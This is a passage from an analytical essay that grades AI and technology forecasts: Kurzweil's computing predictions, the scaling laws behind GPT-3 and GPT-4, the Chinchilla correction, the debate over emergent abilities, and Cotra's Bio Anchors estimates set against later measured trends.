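Luu's scores for several forecasters are the nearest thing to a comparison. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions when praising him as 86% accurate. Luu checked the same list and found 7% of the predictions accurate. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, the programmer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague to score.

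These figures don't show whether using a curve improves forecasts. Kaku and Dixon also relied on exponential growth, and the forecasters were answering different questions. Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked the more accurate forecasters from memory, which Luu admits could bias the comparison. Caplan mostly bet against other people's bold claims, so his perfect score partly reflects how often such claims fail. Luu credits the accurate forecasters with knowing their subject in detail and learning from their errors, and faults Kurzweil for keeping the same method after most of his checkable predictions had failed.

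### Curve claims compared with product claims

Kurzweil's book also allows a comparison within one author's work. Some of his predictions give a computing speed and follow directly from his curve. Others concern products, habits or society, so he also had to judge what people would build and want. The table sorts eight of his predictions into these two groups. None of the graders made this division. The sample is very small and was chosen by hand, so another eight might give a different result.

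| Statement | For | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | curve | true, at a graphics card's peak speed |
| Supercomputers reach 20,000 trillion | 2009 | curve | false; about three years late |
| Networks of idle computers match the brain's capacity | 2009 | curve | networks existed, at about a fifth of the capacity |
| A cheap computer reaches 20,000 trillion | 2019 | curve | false by a factor of over 200 |
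| People mainly use portable computers | 2009 | product | true |
| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | product | false |
| Fully convincing simulated touch is widely available | 2019 | product | false, unanimously |
| People use strong encryption, but privacy remains a major issue | 2019 | social | rated among the most accurate |

On a strict count, the claims based on curves did no better than the others. One of the four curve-based claims was true, one was partly true and two were false, while two of the other four were true and two were false. For 2019, the volunteers gave their highest rating to the statement that an underclass would still exist, a prediction that didn't require a curve.

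The errors in Kurzweil's curve-based predictions can be measured in a way that the error in his prediction that people would dictate most of their text cannot. Kurzweil notes that the largest network of idle computers ran at 3.9 thousand trillion operations per second, though he still marked that prediction correct. In October 2010 the fastest supercomputer was about eight times too slow, or three doublings short. A machine with the required speed began operating in 2012.

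The claim about cheap computers in 2019 failed by much more. Together with the claim for 2009, it requires the speed that $1,000 buys to grow 20,000-fold in ten years. The implied doubling time is

$$\frac{120\ \text{months}}{\log_2 20{,}000} \approx 8.4\ \text{months}$$

Even one doubling a year, the fastest rate Kurzweil had reported, would have produced only about 1,000 trillion calculations per second by 2019. The GeForce RTX 4090, the graphics card used earlier to check Moravec's forecast, went on sale in 2022 for roughly $1,000 in 1999 money. Its peak speed is 83 trillion calculations per second, so almost three years after the deadline it was still about 240 times too slow. Four of them, costing about $4,000 in 1999 money, would be about 60 times too slow. Such cards do the less precise arithmetic common in AI several times faster, but not hundreds of times faster.

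Going from one trillion in 2009 to 83 trillion in late 2022 takes 6.4 doublings, or about one every two years. Kurzweil correctly expected exponential growth but badly overestimated its rate. His choice of threshold also mattered, since the card nearly meets Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's computing power. In a 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil halved his estimate to 10¹⁶ and moved the date for a $1,000 machine to about 2023. The card is still 120 times too slow to meet that revised estimate.

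One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil's software predictions had done better than his hardware ones. Carbon nanotube chips were still far from the market in 2020, but live captions, machine translation in conversation and the wide use of neural networks had arrived, most of them in the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted these in 1999 by extrapolating from the progress of existing translation and speech programs. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that Kurzweil had better judgement about methods than Moravec, who had dismissed neural networks.

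### Early or wrong

Kurzweil's main defence is that his predictions were early rather than wrong. In a film he made, a computer program fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil argues that Kapor would win their bet in that case, but his own vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics expect a program to take many decades to pass the test or never to pass it.

The delayed supercomputer and the telephone translation apps, which appeared in 2009 and became common later, support Kurzweil. Some readers have suggested that most of his 2009 predictions were true by 2019, but nobody has regraded them by Armstrong's method. Many of the predictions would stay true once they became true, so his score should rise with time even if his timing was poor. Most classes and meetings became remote in 2020, as he had predicted for 2019, but because of a pandemic rather than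 an advance in technology.

A consistent delay would be more useful, because one could then correct his other dates. If he was ten years too optimistic, his predictions for 2019 should mostly hold by 2029, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected. With a doubling every two years, the cheap computer would reach his target in about 2038, close to twice the time he allowed. But the supercomputer took thirteen years instead of ten, so no single correction fits both.

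Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum uses the same point to criticize his forecasts, arguing that a company that had relied on his dates for self-driving cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 may still prove more accurate than the hardware forecast behind it, because AI companies did not wait for the cheap computers he expected by 2019.

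## The bet on scaling behind GPT-3 and GPT-4

Moravec and Kurzweil could measure the price of computing power, but they had to guess what more of it would do for AI. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how a language model's loss falls as its developers enlarge the model, train it on more text or use more compute. The paper's formulas contain no dates, and you can't tell from a model's loss what it can do. OpenAI still relied on the formulas when it designed GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than any model measured in the paper.

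### The scaling laws of 2020

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, then fitted three formulas:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

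Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $C$ the compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first formula applies only when the amount of text doesn't limit performance, the second only when model size doesn't, and the third only when compute is divided in the best possible way between model size and text.

A loss of $L$ means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^L$ equally likely tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to ten tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050}$, or 0.89, which lowers it to 2.05, or about eight tokens. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.83, or about six. Ten times the parameters, with ample text, would cut the loss by 16%, and ten times the text, with a large enough model, would cut it by 20%.

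These gains were small for the resources added, but they were regular. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude, and the line showed no sign of bending at the upper end. Network design made little difference. A fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel. A developer who believed the formulas could therefore expect to get a better model by making the same design bigger.

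Kaplan and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers. They had no theory to explain their formulas, so they found it hard to say when to trust them. They also found that the formulas contradict each other at large scale. Their rule for dividing compute put most of it into model size, because large models learn more from each token and use compute most efficiently when training stops early, at about 10% above the loss they would eventually reach. Under this rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. With so little new text, the loss can fall only as $C^{-0.03}$ under the data formula, more slowly than the compute formula predicts. The two predictions meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to fail at or before that point, though its position could be wrong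 by a factor of ten either way.

### What GPT-3 tested

GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, which is close to the predicted crossing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss followed the same kind of curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This tested the method, since the formula came from much smaller models and could have failed.

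GPT-2, the previous model, could do some tasks after seeing only an instruction or a few examples in its input, without further training. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that this skill would improve with model size, as the loss did, and they also tested this with GPT-3. The skill improved on most tasks, but GPT-3 remained weak on several tests of logical inference and reading comprehension. With examples, it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, and beat earlier systems that also answered from memory. Nobody had published numerical forecasts of any of these scores.

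LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, allows a fairly direct comparison with sceptics of scaling. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling model size had recently added only 1.5 points on it, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. The best earlier score was 68.0%, from a model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with some. Size doesn't explain the whole gain, because even a GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the old record when Brown and colleagues presented the task as filling in a blank and gave examples.

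OpenAI trained all eight versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them doesn't show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better with the same compute. The results therefore could not test the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They also couldn't show how much further the trend would continue, or which abilities a lower loss would bring.

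### What people forecast

Gwern, who later drafted the questions for Moravec, made one of the boldest public cases for continuing to scale. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published in 2020, he argued that simple networks would become ever more intelligent if developers gave them enough data and compute. Judging by other large models of the time, he had previously thought that the curves had begun to bend and that further scaling would be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. A published scaling curve contradicted that impression and proved correct.

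Gwern then extended GPT-3's curve to a model with a thousand times the compute:

$$2.57\times\left(3.64\times10^{6}\right)^{-0.048}\approx1.24$$

The same formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he was comparing GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by a quarter. The correction makes his case a little stronger, because the predicted next reduction of 28% would then be at least as large as the last. But the formula lets loss fall toward zero, and he applied it at more than 300 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their own formula to fail. The forecast can't be checked from public data, because OpenAI reported GPT-4's loss only on its own code.

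He did not claim to know what such a model could do, and he knew of nobody who did. The closest he came to forecasting ability was estimating, by eye from the graphs, that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, would be solved by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). People score about 94%. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so the forecast remains unresolved.

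Gwern made several predictions that did not come from the loss curve, and he was wrong about how companies would behave. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. No other laboratory had trained a comparable model by late October of that year, but several had by May 2022, when he wrote a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. In it he predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. He now calls that his most important wrong prediction, because OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later and its rivals hurried to follow. He also expected music generators, which arrived, and image classifiers so large that deliberately altered pictures would no longer fool them, which nobody had demonstrated by 2025.

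In *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He took scaling seriously, but his method was disciplined storytelling. He expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates the same figure for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model known from that period.

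The essay's reputation rests mostly on its broad picture. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo with getting nearly everything right and lists three misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to match strong human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. Scott Alexander wrote that post to announce *AI 2027*, a scenario he had worked on with Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo grades himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Both graders have an interest in the result, as Kurzweil had in the grading of his own forecasts.

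The doubters made fewer claims tied to specific dates. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and was disappointed by the paper. The description was accurate, since OpenAI had kept GPT-2's design except for a change in how the network attends to earlier text. The dispute was about whether size alone could matter so much. By November 2021, nostalgebraist thought almost everyone else was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough (*larger language models may disappoint you*).

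The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was a firmer critic. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes about the everyday world. Given a story about someone who adds grape juice to cranberry juice, for example, GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis argued that more data would make such a system more fluent but not trustworthy. In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law had. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up fluently and reason unreliably.

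Marcus was right about GPT-4's faults. OpenAI itself warned that the model invents facts and makes reasoning errors. His image of a wall fits the results less well. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, up from GPT-3.5's 70.0%.

| Forecaster | Claim | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2020 | Loss keeps falling along the curve in larger models | curve | true for GPT-4, on OpenAI's account |
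| Gwern, 2020 | WinoGrande falls by ten trillion parameters | curve, read by eye | unresolved |
| Gwern, 2020 | An arms race is unlikely | judgement | false |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Largest run reaches about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2024 | a number within a story | about right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI masters Diplomacy in 2025 | judgement | three years too late |
| nostalgebraist, 2020 | GPT-3 is only a larger GPT-2 | knowledge of the design | true |
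| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | judgement | false for GPT-4's test scores |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 still invents facts | judgement | true |

The curve directly supports only the first claim. Judgement did well when forecasters knew the systems closely, as Marcus and nostalgebraist did, but badly at predicting what companies would do. Kokotajlo's essay fits poorly with the view that curves separate good forecasts from bad ones, because most of what people praise in it came from working through events one year at a time.

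### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. For a hundred times the compute, OpenAI's rule gives about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text, while Hoffmann's gives ten times as much of each. At the scale of these models, Hoffmann's rule works out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

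Hoffmann's team then tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on nearly every benchmark the team tried.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if the schedule and the run end together. The 2020 experiments mostly used one fixed schedule. Losses recorded partway through a long run were therefore higher than those a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which distorted the comparison between model size and amount of training text.

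They also wrote the loss in a form with a floor:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the terms. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error from training on a limited amount of text.

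This formula gives a rough estimate of how much the mistake raised GPT-3's loss. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 used $6 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 3\times10^{11}$, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. OpenAI had made GPT-3 more than three times too large and trained it on less than a third as much text. Yet with Hoffmann's constants ($E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406, $B$ = 411, $\alpha$ = 0.34, $\beta$ = 0.28), the predicted loss is 2.00 for the real GPT-3 and 1.96 for the better-proportioned model, a difference of 2%. Researchers at Epoch AI disputed the constants in 2024, but their values make the difference even smaller.

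A large error in dividing compute caused only a small error in the loss, because the curve is nearly flat around the best choice. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same flatness in their own data, where models from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The mistake also made the optimists too cautious about loss, since developers could get a better model from the same budget than the 2020 rule implied.

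The correction also nearly removed the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. If the amount of text grows as the square root of compute, the data formula lets the loss fall as $C^{-0.048}$, almost the rate in the compute formula. They had predicted a breakdown largely because their rule gave the models too little text. The floor still limits how far the loss can fall, and researchers began to worry about the supply of text instead. Forecasts of ever larger parameter counts, however, depended on the old rule and did badly.

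### GPT-4's results, predicted in advance

GPT-4 provides the cleanest test of the method. Training it was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know the result beforehand. It trained smaller models in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law with a minimum loss to their results. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. OpenAI tested the prediction on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. On the published graph, GPT-4's final loss lies on the predicted line. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure for the error.

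OpenAI also predicted a coding ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that run correctly. The researchers found that the average logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

In an invented example, $k$ is 0.1 and a small model passes every problem 10% of the time, so the left side is 2.30. Using a thousand times the compute halves it to 1.15, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 32%. Along a smooth curve like this, more compute can turn a mostly failing model into a useful one.

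The smaller models used for this forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers recorded their predictions before GPT-4's training ended. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

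The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't be used on problems that no existing model can solve, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to know about.

OpenAI also gives an example of a task that misled forecasters. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise from its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 scored very high.

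OpenAI chose which predictions to publish and has kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. No panel of experts forecast GPT-4's loss on that code or its pass rates, so the result shows that the curve was accurate, but comparing it with intuition requires other cases. The curve also predicted the results of a particular training run that someone had already decided to pay for, which is a narrower question than when a given level of AI will arrive.

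### From loss to abilities

There was still the problem Kaplan and colleagues had raised at the start, that loss could fall steadily while models' abilities changed suddenly. They compared loss to the total output of an economy, which grows smoothly but can't be used to predict which technologies will appear.

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to project future benchmark scores directly from the scores of GPT-3's eight versions. The post warned that such projections cannot be derived from the loss formulas, because those describe a different task, predicting the next token.

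In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and extrapolating from the smaller models' performance doesn't predict them. Arithmetic was a standard example. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the full version solved about 80%. If many important abilities are emergent, a curve can predict loss perfectly without helping to predict those abilities.

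Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will produce a correct answer 3% of the time. At 70% per token the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

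This is a good answer to the claim that abilities appear from nowhere. OpenAI's coding forecast worked for a similar reason, because it tracked a quantity that changes smoothly. But this answer helps less with practical forecasts, because someone who needs a correct sum or a working program cares about the strict score. To predict that score, a forecaster must also know how the smooth quantity translates into it.

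Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 30% to the right answer and 20% to the most likely wrong answer. A larger model might assign them 40% and 45%. It assigns more probability to the right answer than the small model did, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, for each question.

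Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI measured how well compute predicts results on BIG-Bench. When he extended the trend to ten times more compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for a combined score over many hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score is more predictable because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The forecasts for individual tasks were still better than chance, but an 18-point error can easily be the difference between a tool people would rely on and one they wouldn't. The forecast of GPT-4's coding performance from smaller models spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute, compared with Owen's tenfold increase.

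Nicholas Lourie and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025. They reanalyzed earlier data on how scores on particular tasks change with scale and found that a simple, predictable trend fit closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless choices, such as which text to measure the loss on, could change the trend completely. Their result is consistent with OpenAI's success, because OpenAI controlled the whole series of models and picked problems on which the small ones gave a usable signal. Forecasters outside a laboratory seldom have either advantage. To predict when an ability that no model yet shows will appear, they need some other way to estimate how much compute it requires.

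## Bio Anchors: a compute-based date for transformative AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI by comparing that training with the computation human brains and evolution have performed. Her report, usually known as Bio Anchors, then extends trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford the training. Cotra warned when she announced the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that her estimates were "very much in flux", but its median date of about 2050 still became a standard reference. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that nothing had influenced his own expectations more, apart from what he took on trust from other people.

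Cotra defines transformative AI as software that could raise the world economy's growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. At that rate, the economy would more than double in four years.

### The compute needed

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the speed a computer needs to run a mind. Cotra also estimated the computation needed to train one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the formula

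$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's last figure. She set $F$ at 10¹⁶ because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

$P$ is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly stable amount of computation per parameter, which suggests about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for a model of this speed. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate $K P^{\alpha}$, the number of training examples such a model needs.

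$H$, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word, or years for abilities that evolution selected over whole lifetimes. For a customer-service agent, it is at most the length of a call. Cotra thought it would be much shorter than that, because learning to write sensible English is probably a large part of the training, and the agent can often choose a good reply without looking ahead to the end of the call. She called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

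Suppose, as a simplification, that the model needs one example per parameter and that the horizon is 32 seconds. Then

$$10^{16} \times 32 \times 3\times10^{14} \approx 10^{32}$$

which matches Cotra's median for short horizons. A horizon of one year would raise the result a millionfold.

She used six anchors in all. Epoch AI lists their medians and the weight she gave each one.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
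|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
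| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, partly because GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. She still doubted the anchor, because DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019, and rich companies could have afforded much more if that were enough for transformative AI.

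She was sceptical of the genome anchor for a similar reason. If the genome's 750 million bytes were the right guide to the number of parameters, it should have cost about $2 million to train a model on the scale of a mouse's brain that could learn new video games the way people do, but nobody had built one.

To estimate the computation done by evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, and that the average one computed no faster than a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP implies about 10,000 FLOP per second for each ancestor.

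The formula is precise, but no measurement determines the weights. They record how plausible Cotra found each comparison.

### From compute to a date

The anchors describe what training would require with the methods of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends, mainly from 2025 onwards:

- better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years;
- the price of compute halves every 2.5 years or so, until it has fallen about a millionfold;
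- spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the output of the largest national economy.

She chose the limit on spending by looking at national projects such as the Manhattan Project. If the halving time for algorithms is 2.5 years, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

$$2^{1/2.5}\times 2^{1/2.5}\times 2^{1/2}\approx 2.5$$

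She expected faster growth before 2025, as companies caught up with what they could already afford.

Combining the trends with the weighted anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. It also lists another forecast of 8% for the same year, based on general reasoning about how long hard research goals take.

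### How fast effective compute grew

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up further progress, and this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. His central estimate was that AI able to automate 20% of tasks takes 100 times more effective compute than AI able to automate 1%, and that automating all tasks takes another 10,000 times more. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the model's assumptions.

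In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI, and Scott Alexander used the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to examine what Cotra got right and wrong. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending and the price of compute, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their large error was in algorithmic progress.

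| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first expected figure follows from the other two. The expected growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute alone are both 3.6 by coincidence. The expected 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 that Cotra's trends give for the years after 2025. Crox compared that 2.5 with about 12, so the models' error is larger by his numbers.

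GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and a threshold of 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude higher. At the two growth rates, the wait is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6}\approx 22\ \text{years}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7}\approx 12\ \text{years}$$

Starting in 2020, these give 2042 and 2032. Correcting only the growth of physical compute shortens the wait from 22 years to 18, while correcting only algorithmic progress shortens it to 13.

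The same calculation gives a date for each of Cotra's medians. The dates based on 3.6-fold growth are earlier than hers would be, because the calculation leaves out the slowdown she expected after 2025 and her limits on spending and prices.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
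| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Long horizons require 100,000 times as much compute as short ones. Effective compute would take nine years to grow that much at the slower rate, but only five at the faster one. By this calculation, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2025. The world economy did not start growing at 20% a year, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor little weight.

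Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 after two changes by Crox, though Alexander mentions only the use of Epoch AI's numbers. Crox updated the growth rates, which alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he admitted that this figure was hard to ground in evidence. This estimate lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and Crox settled on an average of 2030 after considering faster and slower scenarios. Measured trends therefore account for about six years of the revision, and much of the rest comes from a new guess about how much compute full automation requires.

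### Where the estimate of algorithmic progress came from

Cotra took her rate mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012, at sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and the requirement halved about every 16 months over the period.

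Cotra thought the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall more slowly than the compute needed for a narrow benchmark. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure progress on a transformative model, and reducing its compute might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace, which covered six fields and was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this, and that some readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

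Part of the error came from Cotra's judgement. A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, which she cut to about 30%. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, the 22-year wait in the example would have been 18 years. That rate was also far too low, because the study measured progress on a different kind of problem. The difference between 68% and the later estimate of 200% accounts for the other five years of the correction.

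According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings. They still have many to find on problems at the limit of what AI can do. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, no single rate applies to every task, and a forecaster must decide which tasks most resemble a transformative one.

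The uncertainty is still large. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute requirement for image classifiers halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Epoch AI's central figure for language models is about threefold a year, and the ranges it used in 2023 together run from 1.6-fold to 5.6-fold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years at the low end and nine at the high end.

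### Tournament forecasts of the same inputs

In a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about some of the same quantities. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared their answers with Epoch AI's estimates. The table adds Cotra's figures.

| Quantity | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 | Later evidence |
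|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | GPT-4 about $50 million; GPT-4.5 about $400 million |
| Growth in that cost per year | 41% from 2025 | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
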